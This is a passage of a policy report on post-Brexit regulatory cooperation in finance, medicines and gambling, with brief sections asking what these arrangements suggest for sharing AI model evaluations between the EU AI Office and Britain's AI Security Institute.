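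ESMA also classes UK clearing houses that matter to the stability of the EU's financial system as Tier 2. It has placed LCH and ICE Clear Europe in Tier 2 and the smaller LME Clear in Tier 1, FX News Group reported in *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*. Tier 2 clearing houses must meet EU requirements, and both ESMA and the Bank of England supervise them.

The EU has tried to reduce its dependence on clearing houses outside the EU. A 2024 law requires EU firms with large positions to keep an active account at a clearing house in the EU and, since June 2025, to clear some trades there. ESMA's *First annual report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026) found a "moderate but still limited" increase in activity at EU clearing houses, mostly among smaller firms. The law firm A&O Shearman reported in *ESMA reports early impact of AAR on EU clearing activity* (2026)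 that some firms had moved their positions to the EU entirely. ESMA published its findings only a year after the requirement to clear trades in the EU began, and a fuller assessment is to follow. The Commission's report is due by the end of December 2026.

The same dependence gives the EU reasons both to extend the permission and to end it, as PostTrade 360 pointed out in *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated* (2025). Britain could also weaken its own case for equivalence, which rested on having copied EU law. It is now replacing that law with a rulebook written by the Bank of England, under a plan set out in HM Treasury's *Updating the UK's regulatory framework for central counterparties* (2025). Even if the new rules are just as strict, they could give the Commission grounds for a review.

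### The Swiss stock exchange

EU law requires investment firms to trade most shares either inside the EU or on a foreign exchange that the Commission has declared equivalent. The rule covered Swiss companies whose shares traded in the EU, such as Nestlé. Without equivalence, a broker in Frankfurt could not normally buy those shares in Zurich, where most of the trading took place.

In December 2017 the Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges for one year, but at about the same time it recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia without an end date. The difference was political, because the EU wanted Switzerland to sign the framework agreement on following EU law that later also held up recognition of Swiss medical devices. The Commission extended the recognition once, to 30 June 2019, and then let it lapse. Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired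 on Sunday 30 June* (2019) attributed this to lack of progress on the framework. The Swiss Bankers Association said in *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019) that Switzerland had long met all the technical requirements. The association represents an interested industry, but the Commission's own explanation was the framework, not any fault in Swiss supervision.

Switzerland had prepared a response on 30 November 2018, when its government adopted a rule under which foreign exchanges would need Swiss permission to trade Swiss shares (Federal Council, 2018). The Federal Department of Finance activated the rule against the EU from 1 July 2019 (*FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). Finextra reported in *Time runs out on Swiss equivalence* (2019) that EU exchanges had to stop trading more than 300 Swiss shares.

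This looked like retaliation, but it also solved the legal problem, because the EU's trading rule did not apply to shares that EU exchanges no longer traded regularly. EU firms could therefore go on buying Swiss shares in Zurich. The Swiss exchange kept its customers, and exchanges in the EU lost some business.

Switzerland moved the measure into permanent law on 1 January 2024, according to SIF, the Swiss government's office for international finance. By that spring the EU had changed its rules so that they no longer restricted trading in Swiss shares, Swissinfo reported. Switzerland never regained equivalence, but after this change it no longer needed it. It later took the EU off its list of restricted jurisdictions.

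Switzerland could do this because Zurich was the natural place to trade its companies' shares. British exchanges had no such protection for the EU shares they traded, and when the Commission did not grant them equivalence, most of that trading left London on the first working day of 2021. That month Amsterdam overtook London as Europe's largest centre for share trading, with about €9.2 billion a day against €8.6 billion.

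Each equivalence decision covers only one area of law, so a dispute over one need not affect the others. For example, the EU has treated Swiss insurance rules as equivalent since 2016, with no end date, and it kept that decision when the Swiss stock exchange lost its recognition.

### The memorandum and the forum

Britain and the EU promised in December 2020 to set up regular cooperation on financial rules. Officials had settled the text of a memorandum by March 2021, but the two sides did not sign it until 27 June 2023, mainly because of their dispute over Northern Ireland, according to White & Case's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation in Financial Services finally signed*.

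The European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding establishing a framework for financial services regulatory cooperation* (2023) created a Joint EU-UK Financial Regulatory Forum, which should meet at least twice a year. The Commission and the British finance ministry, HM Treasury, run it and may invite supervisors and other experts. When they can share the information, they should tell each other about planned rules early enough to spot cross-border problems. They can also discuss decisions to grant or withdraw equivalence, although each side still decides alone. The memorandum creates no legal rights or duties, and either side can end it at any time.

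The forum has met a little less often than planned. HM Treasury's *Joint EU-UK Financial Regulatory Forum* (2024), a running collection of the forum's statements, shows only one meeting in 2024, two in 2025 and one in March 2026. The Bank of England, the FCA, the European Central Bank and the three EU agencies attended the March 2026 meeting, according to the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Joint EU-UK Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026). They discussed bank capital, digital assets, securitisation and climate reporting. The published statement mostly records updates and exchanges of views. It does not mention any rule that either side changed as a result, though officials might agree such changes in private.

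The EU holds similar forums with the United States and Japan, so Britain has no special status in this respect. The U.S. forum met in June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026). The forum with Japan has a firmer basis because it rests on a trade agreement.

Supervisors also deal with each other directly. When the transition period ended, agreements took effect that the FCA and the Bank of England had signed with ESMA and national regulators to exchange information and cooperate on individual firms. The FCA's agreements with national regulators let European fund companies keep using portfolio managers in London. British supervisors also join their EU counterparts in the groups that oversee large cross-border banks. This work needs specialists who know the firms, so it probably maintains more technical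 contact than the forum does, but its purpose is to apply existing rules.

### World standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the main international standards for banks, such as how much capital they need to absorb losses. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including Britain, Switzerland, Canada, the United States and the EU. Norway is not a member, although it applies the EU's bank rules. The committee has no legal power. Its members agree on a text by consensus and promise to apply it at home.

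Staff from the member authorities do the technical work, so a Bank of England specialist can still help draft a rule that later appears in EU law. The committee finished its latest major package, the final part of Basel III, in December 2017. Britain, then an EU member, helped negotiate it and plans to apply its own version from January 2027. The EU turned the package into a regulation in 2024 and has applied most of it since January 2025. British officials will still help negotiate any future package in the committee, but they will have no vote when the EU turns it into law.

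The EU does not always copy what it agreed to in Basel, so an outsider who wins a change to the Basel standard may still see it dropped from EU law. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged that the EU's version of the earlier capital rules departed materially from the standard, partly because it was more lenient on loans to small businesses.

Other bodies cover the rest of finance. The Financial Stability Board, chaired since July 2025 by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, watches for risks across the whole financial system. Separate organisations bring together securities regulators and insurance supervisors. The European Commission's account of the March 2026 forum repeatedly mentions these bodies and Britain's 2027 G20 presidency as opportunities to continue discussions.

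### Influence kept and lost

Nobody appears to have counted whether British and EU supervisors meet less often than before Brexit, so the evidence is indirect. The clearest sign of lost influence is Britain's limited access to the EU market. Britain has far fewer equivalence permits than Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or China, according to a *Financial Times* newsletter by Philip Stafford, reproduced by Tapper (2026) in *Do you think the EU will shift position on the City?*. Britain's rules are close to the EU's, but Stafford says Brussels held back permits to stop business moving to London, a bigger competitor than Jakarta or Mexico City.

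British and EU rules have also diverged. Britain has ended the cap on bankers' bonuses and rewritten rules on short selling, hedge funds, investment research and disclosures to investors. The EU kept the cap and passed separate laws on cryptoassets and on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Solvency II, which both sides once wrote together, now exists in two versions that they amend separately. This divergence doesn't prove that Britain has lost influence, since it may have welcomed the freedom to change rules it disliked, such as the bonus cap, which it had opposed from the start.

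Other rules have stayed similar. The EU and Britain had already signed up to the world standards on bank capital and derivatives that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and Stafford gives this as one reason why Britain never scrapped EU rules on a large scale. The EU, Britain and Switzerland have also all chosen 11 October 2027 as the date to start settling share trades within one day instead of two. This shows that they can coordinate without common institutions when a mismatch would hurt all three, although ESMA recommended the date first and Britain and Switzerland followed the EU's lead.

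The City of London has shown little interest in recovering its vote by following EU law. Stafford wrote before the November 2026 summit that City firms largely think Britain's financial industry is too big to take rules from anyone else. Neither of the alignment agreements announced at the summit covers finance. Stafford thought the EU might be the one to raise the subject in later talks, because its financial markets have grown more slowly than many competitors'.

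### Does AI evaluation resemble finance?

British and Swiss supervisors kept influence in finance partly because world standards existed before the EU wrote its laws. The Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988, set banks' minimum capital at 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk, and the EU wrote that figure into law the following year. AI evaluation has no standard as settled. The international network of AI institutes published its first full guidance two years after the AI Act became law, and that guidance sets no threshold that a model must meet.

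The history of the 1988 agreement suggests how a small group might set a standard for AI. Talks among the committee's members had moved slowly until British and American regulators announced a joint proposal in January 1987. Other countries then had a strong reason to negotiate, because their banks had branches in London and New York and might have had to meet the Anglo-American rules anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart could also agree on a common way of testing models, but neither can stop a company from selling a model that fails, so other governments would be under much less pressure to join them. The EU's AI Office has that power, so others are more likely to adapt to the EU's methods.

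The EU's dependence on London is a closer parallel, but the EU needed British clearing houses because the contracts were there and would have been costly to move. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the EU's reliance on American developers, whose models its companies use. Britain's knowledge of how to test those models gives it less leverage, because the Commission can get much of that knowledge without granting anything in return. AISI's early access to unreleased models gives Britain more leverage, but that access depends on Washington.

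The EU would have to change the AI Act before it could make an equivalence decision for AI evaluations. Britain would fail tests like those for clearing houses, because it has no general AI law to compare with the EU's. Even a country that passed could lose its permission because of an unrelated negotiation. The Commission let a Swiss permission lapse to gain leverage in one, and Switzerland escaped most of the damage only because it had a way round the rule.

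The financial forum would be easier to copy for AI. The AI Office and AISI could use one to tell each other about planned rules and test methods, and the digital partnership planned for 2027 could provide for it. The dispute over Northern Ireland delayed the financial forum's finished text for more than two years, and an unrelated dispute could delay an AI forum in the same way.

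## What became of shared medicines assessment after Britain left?

British scientists used to lead many of the EU's drug assessments. They lost that role when Britain left the EU, and the EU gave their work to other national regulators. Britain's regulator has since based most of its approvals of new drugs on decisions the EU had already made. British specialists still help write the worldwide guidelines for drug trials, and they review some drugs jointly with regulators outside Europe.

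### How the EU assesses a drug

A company that wants to sell a new type of medicine in the EU usually makes a single application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA coordinates the assessment, but national regulators supply most of the scientists. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, its network includes more than 50 national authorities and over 5,000 experts.

For each application, the EMA's committee on human medicines appoints two of its members, from different countries, as rapporteur and co-rapporteur to lead the assessment. EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, a training text for patients, explains that they work separately, each with a team from their own national agency and sometimes from others. Each team judges the drug's effects, notes weaknesses in the data and lists questions for the company. At least one other committee member then reviews both reports.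 The committee recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission issues a licence valid throughout the EU.

The AI Office's Scientific Panel also has rapporteurs, but they serve as individuals. An EMA rapporteur brings a national agency's staff and records, and the EMA pays the agency for the work.

### Britain's share of the work

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was lead or co-lead for a quarter of the more than 900 human medicines approved by this route, according to Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator Has Key Role in One in Four EU-Wide Approvals*. Each drug normally has two leads, so the MHRA held roughly one in eight of the leading roles.

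The MHRA's influence went beyond individual drugs. In 2015–16, the last financial year before the referendum, it led or co-led on 20 newly authorised medicines, led 96 European scientific advice meetings and chaired three of five EMA scientific committees, according to annual review minutes reported by Brennan (2016) in *MHRA*.

Estimates of its total contribution vary. A 2017 report cited in *EMA Loses More Than 100 Staffers in Move to Amsterdam, Board Says* (Brennan, 2019) found that British experts made up 15% of the EMA's experts and did about 20% of its scientific work. A witness from the charity Genetic Alliance told the House of Commons health committee that the MHRA led between 20% and 35% of the EMA's licensing and safety-monitoring work, according to the committee's March 2018 report, *Brexit*. These figures are higher than one in eight partly because they count more kinds of work,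 such as monitoring drugs already on sale.

The British government hoped that this record would earn it a continuing place. Theresa May, then prime minister, proposed "associate membership" of the EMA, and the committee agreed that both sides would benefit. But EU leaders had already ruled out letting Britain take part in the single market sector by sector, and Britain left without associate membership. Witnesses had disagreed about how much British expertise still counted. Suzanne Halliday of the British Standards Institution said the attitude in Europe was already "You are leaving. Why would we care what you think?" Steve Bates of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, said he did not get that sense in his meetings, where European colleagues still wanted a capable, science-based voice.

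### The handover and its costs

The EMA's offices were in London, so it had to move as well. It closed them on 1 March 2019 and began work in Amsterdam on 11 March. In 2018 it had expected to lose 30% of its staff, according to Mezher (2018), in *EMA*, but the number fell by about 14%, from 897 to 775 by December 2019. EMA's *Annual activity report 2019* (2020) put the extra cost of Brexit and the move at €51.44 million. The agency suspended almost all its work on publishing data and postponed several computer projects. It also remained responsible for its old London premises, so it became a landlord outside the EU against its wishes.

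The European Medicines Agency protected its drug assessments and recommended 66 new human medicines for approval in 2019. But Pink Sheet's *EMA Chief Says Brexit Has Impaired Ability To Support R&D* reported the agency's head as saying that cutting other activities had made it harder to keep up with new science.

In April 2018 the EMA completed its plan for the drugs that British agencies oversaw, reassigning more than 370 human and veterinary medicines to regulators in the 27 remaining member states, Iceland and Norway (EMA, *Redistribution of UK's portfolio of centrally authorised products*). EMA's *Redistribution of the UK centrally authorised product portfolio* (2018) sets out how the agency chose the new regulators. If Britain had been rapporteur for a human medicine, the co-rapporteur normally took over, up to a limit of ten medicines for each national agency. If Britain had been co-rapporteur,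 the job normally went to the member who had reviewed the original assessment, up to a limit of 15. Generic medicines, which need less work after approval, went to agencies that wanted more experience.

The EU could replace the MHRA partly because a second country had already studied most of these drugs. Norway and Iceland could take some of the work because they belong to the European Economic Area, although they have no vote on the laws the EMA applies. Britain's representatives stopped attending the EMA's scientific meetings, working parties and board on 1 February 2020, according to *EMA, MHRA post last minute Brexit information*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

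The MHRA lost income as well as influence. Fees pay for all its regulation of medicines, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2016/17* (2017), and the EMA had been an important customer. PoliticsHome's *Brexit Has Left A £30m Funding Black Hole At Medicines Regulator* reports that a senior MHRA official put the cost of the Brexit changes at £20 million to £30 million. A spokesperson did not dispute the figure but said the health ministry had provided £12.8 million to compensate. The MHRA's *Correction Slip* (2021) shows that its accounts instead described that money as part of its preparation for leaving the EU.

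In 2021 the MHRA confirmed plans to cut about 300 jobs, more than one in five, according to Civil Service World's *Medicines regulator MHRA to cut hundreds of jobs*. Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans* listed Brexit among the reasons, along with general financial pressures, the government's life sciences strategy, and a review's recommendation that the agency focus more on patients.

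### From EU decisions to a list of trusted regulators

At the start of 2021, the MHRA automatically converted existing EU licences into British ones unless the company objected. For new drugs, it ran a procedure that relied on the European Commission's decisions. On 1 January 2024, it replaced this with the International Recognition Procedure, which accepts assessments by regulators in Australia, Canada, the EU and European Economic Area, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

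The MHRA calls these bodies "reference regulators". The September 2025 version of its *International Recognition Procedure* requires the reference regulator to have done its own full review. A Swiss approval that relied on the EMA does not count, and neither does an emergency approval. The MHRA can still reject a drug if it finds the evidence too weak.

Suppose a company has developed the first drug of its kind for a kidney disease, and the EMA's committee has recommended approval. The company can apply in Britain before the Commission issues the EU licence. It first checks that the British product will have the same ingredients and form as the European one, and that the applicant is established in the UK, the EU or the European Economic Area.

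The company then fills in an online form that determines whether the application follows a 60-day or a 110-day timetable. The 60-day timetable is for drugs approved abroad within the previous two years that raise none of a long list of complications. Being the first of its kind is one of those complications, so this drug goes on the 110-day timetable. The same would happen if the main trial had no comparison group, or if the company planned to use a factory that the EMA had not assessed. The MHRA needs the form at least six weeks before the application because the drug contains a new active substance.

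Next the company submits the file that the EMA's committee reviewed, including the company's answers to the committee's questions. It adds every version of the EMA's assessment reports, the approved product information and a list of any differences between the European and British files. MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* supplementary guidance requires the assessment package to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. The EMA has no duty to send any of these documents. The company must also declare and explain any refusal of the drug by another reference regulator and any application it has withdrawn.

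| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 14 days before the start | The MHRA checks that the application is complete |
| Day 0 | The 110-day timetable starts |
| Before day 70 | The MHRA reviews the file and can consult the Commission on Human Medicines, its independent expert advisers |
| Day 70 | If the MHRA has questions, it can stop the clock for up to 60 days while the company answers |
| Day 110 | The MHRA decides, or moves the application to the ordinary 210-day timetable if major objections remain |

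If nothing goes wrong, the company waits about four months, or six if it uses the full 60 days to answer questions. A simpler drug on the 60-day timetable could have a licence about ten weeks after the company applies. The MHRA has since revised its guidance, and in July 2026 added material on the procedure's scope, validation and timetable extensions, according to the change log in MHRA (2026).

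According to Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, the head of the procedure said that companies using the EMA as their reference regulator could expect approval within 60 days, while those using other regulators might wait longer. Britain inherited its rules and file format from the EU, so an EMA file needs the least adjustment. The EU has no equivalent procedure for drugs that the MHRA has assessed.

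### Do British patients wait longer?

Before Britain left, David Jeffreys, a vice-president of the Japanese drug company Eisai, predicted that British patients might get new medicines 12, 18 or 24 months later than if Britain had stayed in the European system, according to *Evaluating the impact of Brexit on the pharmaceutical industry*. He expected companies to apply first in the United States, Japan and the European system. The article also points to Britain's small market, which accounts for only about 3% of world sales of new medicines.

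The first year's figures were much better than that. *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* examined 97 new medicines authorised in 2021 by at least one of four regulators. The median lag was 320.5 days at the EMA, 348 days at the MHRA and 438 days at Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. The MHRA was about four weeks behind the EMA, but the data do not show whether it worked more slowly or companies applied to it later, because the MHRA did not publish application dates.

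More recent evidence is less favourable. In *The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK*, presented in November 2026, Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues compared approvals of new active substances from 2021 to 2024.

| Regulator | New active substances approved | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA) | 219 | 1.6 |
| EU (EMA) | 127 | 5.3 |
| Switzerland (Swissmedic) | 124 | 11.4 |
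| Britain (MHRA) | 99 | 7.9 |

On these figures, new drugs reached Britain 2.6 months later than they reached the EU. The study also found that 63% of the MHRA's approvals relied on earlier EU decisions and 10% on decisions by other foreign regulators.

To estimate how much of the delay came from Brexit, the researchers used a "difference-in-differences" model on data from 2016 to 2024, which compares the change in the MHRA's approval lags after Brexit with the change at the EMA over the same period. Events that slowed both regulators equally, such as a pandemic, should cancel out. The model's estimate was 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, which means that approval took about 2.14 times as long.

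That percentage sounds worse than the delay in months. Before 2021, an EU licence covered Britain automatically, so the MHRA could hardly be later than the EMA for those drugs. Part of the measured effect is the loss of that automatic licence, and some of it may be time companies spent deciding whether to apply. The data also cover only the first year of the International Recognition Procedure, so they are weak evidence of whether it has shortened the wait. RAPS has since reported that the MHRA's 2025–26 annual report shows an increase in approvals (*MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*).

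The studies don't support the prediction of a one- or two-year wait for the drugs that reach Britain. But comparing waiting times can miss drugs that companies never submit for approval there. The MHRA approved 28 fewer new substances than the EMA over the four years, and Imperial College London's *Post-Brexit medicine approvals* raised the possibility that some companies don't think the British market is worth the effort. Some of the 28 may have reached Britain after 2024.

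### Factory inspections and batch tests

The trade agreement between Britain and the EU preserved one part of the old system. When either side officially inspects a medicine factory on its own territory, the other accepts the inspection and the resulting certificate. If MHRA inspectors approve a factory in Yorkshire, German inspectors don't normally need to visit it. For factories elsewhere, such as in India, each side may accept the other's certificates but doesn't have to. These inspections check whether a factory makes medicines consistently and cleanly, not whether a drug works.

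The agreement does not cover batch testing, in which a laboratory checks samples from each batch before sale. When Britain was a member, a test done in one member state was valid in all of them. A batch made in Britain now needs testing again in the EU, while Britain has chosen to keep accepting tests done there. The EU has given better terms to some countries that never belonged to it. LexBlog's *UK parliamentary report published on the impact of Brexit* (2018) listed Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia among the countries whose existing agreements allowed cooperation on matters such as confidential information, factory standards and batch testing.

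### Guidelines and joint reviews outside the EU

Drug regulators in most large markets follow guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry agree how to test medicines and present the results. Its best-known guideline, on good clinical practice, covers matters such as protecting trial participants and keeping reliable records. Member regulators usually write ICH guidelines into their own rules.

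The MHRA used to belong to the EU's delegation and sat on many of the expert groups that draft the guidelines. In 2018 the House of Commons health committee urged the government to seek a separate seat, and the MHRA became a full member in 2022. As in banking, British experts can therefore still help write a worldwide text, such as a trial guideline that the EMA later applies, but Britain has no part in the EU's decision to adopt it.

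Britain also joined two groups that review individual drugs together. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide the work of reviewing an application. One might examine how the company makes the drug while another examines the clinical trials. They comment on each other's reports, and each country then makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration runs the other group, Project Orbis, for cancer drugs. Companies apply to several countries at about the same time, and the regulators discuss the evidence during their reviews.

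These schemes can be faster than the EU. Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025), in *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit*, looked at 21 products that the MHRA had approved through the two schemes by November 2023, 17 of them through Project Orbis. The MHRA approved them 54 days earlier on average than the EMA. But the sample is small, and four of the products had no European licence. Companies also chose to submit these drugs early, so they are a poor guide to the average drug. A licence doesn't guarantee treatment on the National Health Service (NHS). England's assessors had considered 14 of the 21 products and recommended nine.

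### Following EU assessments from outside

The EMA has a scheme called OPEN that lets some foreign regulators follow its assessments as they happen. It began in December 2020 with Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and the EMA later extended it to other medicines. The first participants were the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, together with the World Health Organization. Under confidentiality agreements, their experts can read the assessment reports, attend discussions and comment. They have no vote on the EMA's recommendation, and each regulator makes its own decision at home.

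The MHRA was not one of the first participants and is not known to have joined since. It can read the EMA's full reports through the recognition procedure, but only after the EMA's committee has reached its view, too late for British comments to affect the assessment. Swiss experts can comment earlier, although Switzerland has never been an EU member.

### Could AI institutes share assessments in the same way?

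Medicines regulators can use each other's work because they look at similar evidence. A drug company must hand over its trial results and manufacturing details to get a licence. ICH guidelines set out how to run the trials, and a common file format lets the company send much the same file to several countries. Regulators that have confidentiality agreements with each other can also discuss unpublished data.

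AI institutes have some similar arrangements. Britain's partnership with Canada provides for exchanging sensitive reports. AISI and the AI Office both see developers' confidential material, but neither has announced an agreement to share it with the other.

Agreed methods are at an earlier stage for AI than for medicines. The international network's 2026 guidance on automated tests has no legal force, whereas regulators apply ICH guidelines when they decide whether to license a drug. The institutes also have no standard file that a developer can send to each of them.

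AI models would be harder to handle even with such a file. Under the British procedure, a drug counts as the same product if it has the same form and the same ingredients in the same amounts. A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name, and a test of the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. Before the AI Office could rely on a test done in London, the two sides would have to decide which changes make a test out of date.

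The recognition procedure suggests a way to share results without a treaty. The AI Office could ask developers to submit every outside evaluation of a model in full, including AISI's, and to declare any test they had stopped or left unfinished. That would make it harder for developers to send only favourable reports. The MHRA's ban on redactions would be hard to copy, though, because a full report on a model's weaknesses might contain working instructions for getting past its safeguards.

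## How do gambling regulators cooperate without common EU rules?

Gambling regulators in Europe cooperate by choice, through a forum, private test laboratories that several of them trust, and agreements between individual authorities. The EU has no shared system for approving gambling like the one it has for medicines, and each member state writes its own rules and issues its own licences. When Britain left the EU, its gambling companies lost a legal freedom to serve customers in member states. But the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, did not lose a seat in an EU rule-making body, because it had none, and it still works with its EU counterparts.

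### National licences under EU law

Gambling is an economic activity under the EU treaties, so in principle a company in one member state can offer it in another. But EU case law has accepted several national restrictions as justified, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Online gambling in the EU* (2013). After consulting on the subject, the European Commission (2012) concluded that it was not appropriate to propose a gambling law "at this stage", and it has not proposed one since.

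Without common rules, each state chooses its own level of protection, within limits set by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026) concerned a player in Germany who lost money on virtual slot machines and lottery betting between 2019 and 2021. Two companies with Maltese licences ran the games, which German law prohibited at the time. The Court held that Germany could ban the games even though Malta supervised the operators, and that EU law did not prevent the player from reclaiming his stakes.

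A Maltese licence is therefore valid only in Malta and in any state that chooses to recognise it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a certificate from a notified body in Malta is valid in Germany because both countries apply the same law.

British gambling companies thus lost a narrower freedom than a bank's passport. A company based in the EU can challenge a national restriction as inconsistent or disproportionate, and can apply for licences that a state reserves for companies from the EEA. A British company now needs a base in the EEA to do either.

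### Britain's list of trusted places

Britain accepted other countries' gambling licences for seven years after the Gambling Act 2005 took effect in 2007. Under the Act, an online operator needed a British licence only if it kept some of its equipment in Britain. Operators based elsewhere could take British customers, and could advertise to them if they held a licence from an EEA state, Gibraltar or a place on the government's "White List". According to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014), the list consisted of Alderney in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man, Tasmania, and Antigua and Barbuda.

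To join the list, a place had to show that it had robust regulation, fair taxes, and the skills and political will to enforce its rules. It then had to report changes in its law and name its licensed operators. British ministers could remove it from the list. The process was close to an EU equivalence decision, except that EEA states and Gibraltar did not have to pass the test.

British ministers had hoped that their regulator's good practice would raise standards across Europe. But the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* (2012) explained why they wanted to end the arrangement:

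- Countries disagreed about standards and software testing, so British customers' protection depended on which site they used.
- Sites from newer European licensing countries were targeting British customers, and the Gambling Commission knew very little about how those countries supervised them.
- Overseas operators did not have to report suspicious bets on British sport, and some operators and regulators refused requests for information, citing data protection.
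- When a customer complained that a site had not paid out winnings, the Commission could only refer them to the overseas regulator.

The UK government accepted that most of the operators already had effective supervision. It still withdrew recognition from all jurisdictions, including those such as Alderney that had passed its test. Under the 2014 Act, anyone who knowingly serves customers in Great Britain needs a Gambling Commission licence, wherever they are based. A legal challenge delayed this requirement, and Fieldfisher's *The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 commencement date delayed* reported that existing overseas operators had until 23 October 2014 to apply for a licence to continue.

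Britain's experience suggests that a regulator relying on another's checks needs the right to see the evidence and follow up complaints. Otherwise, it is accountable to the public for supervision it can't inspect. The same would apply to the AI Office if it accepted foreign evaluations.

### Gibraltar before and after Brexit

Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern coast, built a gambling industry that serves customers elsewhere. It left the EU with Britain. Its access to British customers did not depend on EU law, because the Court of Justice had ruled in 2017 that gambling services from Gibraltar to Britain were internal to one member state (Wery, 2017, *Jeux en ligne*). Britain also guaranteed that access after Brexit, but Gibraltar's companies still had to protect their business in the EU.

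Spanish licensing rules were one reason gambling operators moved business out of Gibraltar. A lawyer quoted by SoloAzar said that Spain required a base in the EEA, so operators that kept their Spanish business in Gibraltar would have lost their Spanish licences when Brexit took effect. Other states wanted servers inside the EU. The table uses company plans and staff numbers that Gibraltar Finance reported in 2019.

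| Operator | Staff in Gibraltar | Response to Brexit |
|---|---|---|
| GVC | More than 1,000 | Moved two servers and some staff to Ireland, used Maltese licences, kept its headquarters |
| bet365 | About 550 | Announced a move of most operations to Malta |
| William Hill | About 350 | Stayed, but moved its Spanish-licensed business to Malta |
| 888 | 230 | Stayed, but took a Maltese licence, set up an Irish server and moved its Spanish-licensed business to Malta |

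bet365 had held a Maltese licence since 2015. In its statement, reproduced in Racing Post's *Brexit fears lead to bet365 moving bulk of operation in Gibraltar*, the company gave EU market access as one reason for the move and the difficulty of running several sites as another. Most of the others could keep their specialists where they were, because a second licence and a server were enough.

The EU and Britain signed a treaty on Gibraltar on 14 July 2026 and have applied it provisionally since 15 July. It removes routine checks at the land border with Spain, protects cross-border workers, and lets personal data move freely in return for alignment with EU data protection rules. The UK government's *Summary* (2026) lists chapters on air, sea and road transport but none on gambling, so a Gibraltar licence gives no more access to EU customers than before.

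About two-thirds of Gibraltar's gambling staff live across the border, according to *Minister Feetham's Address at the KPMG Gibraltar Gaming eSummit 2026* (Feetham, 2026). The treaty secures their movement across the border but not acceptance of their employers' licences. Feetham, the minister responsible for gambling, also estimated that higher British gambling taxes would cost Gibraltar around £40 million in corporate tax. Gibraltar is more exposed to decisions in London now that it no longer depends on EU rules.

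### Malta's law against foreign judgments

EU countries still disagree about whether a gambling licence from one member state is valid in another. Malta has licensed more than 300 online operators, and players in Austria and Germany have sued some of them for refunds because the operators had no local licence. In June 2023 Malta passed a law, still known as Bill 55, that requires its courts to refuse to enforce foreign judgments in these cases if the service was lawful under Maltese law. A Maltese court used the law to reject an Austrian judgment for about €488,000, according to CSB Group, a Maltese advisory firm.

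EU countries normally have to enforce each other's civil judgments. In June 2025 the European Commission began infringement proceedings against Malta over Article 56A, which restricts that enforcement. The proceedings were still open in July 2026, according to the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates (2026). The Malta Gaming Authority argued in its *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* that the law only confirmed a long-standing public policy and did not block every judgment.

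Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026) that Malta's Bill 55 was "manifestly incompatible" with EU rules and that protecting an important national industry could not justify it. But he advised the Court not to answer the Austrian judges' question about the law. Their case was about whether a lawyer had been careless in advising a company that funded players' claims, so they didn't need to know whether the Maltese law was valid. The Court declared the request inadmissible on 19 November 2026, according to Goldsmith's *ECJ sidesteps ruling on compatibility of Malta's Bill 55 with EU law* (2026).

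The Court has not ruled on whether the law is valid, more than three years after Malta passed it. But in May 2026 it decided that courts may take the law into account when creditors ask them to freeze an operator's bank accounts, according to FFF Legal's *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments is a relevant factor*.

### The regulators' forum

The Gaming Regulators European Forum (GREF) lets officials from EU and non-EU countries compare problems and methods. Its members include the British, French, German, Maltese and Norwegian regulators, and the Isle of Man also takes part. The forum has no power to make rules, so it does not need to reserve votes for EU states.

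Regulators from outside the EU help to run the Gaming Regulators European Forum (GREF). SBC News' *GREF announces new board* (2025) listed Tim Miller of Britain's Gambling Commission as treasurer and Atle Hamar of the Norwegian regulator as a board member, beside officials from EU states. The forum also had a British company as its legal body from May 2017, eleven months after the Brexit referendum, to October 2024, according to Companies House's *Gaming Regulators European Forum Limited*.

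In June 2026 the forum met in Sofia, where regulators discussed illegal sites, cross-border enforcement and money laundering. Regulators also sign bilateral agreements. The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *International Regulatory Co-Operation* lists agreements with regulators in Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Malta and Norway, among others. Officials can learn a great deal through these contacts, but regulators have no duty to adopt a better method they learn about.

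### Joint action against illegal sites

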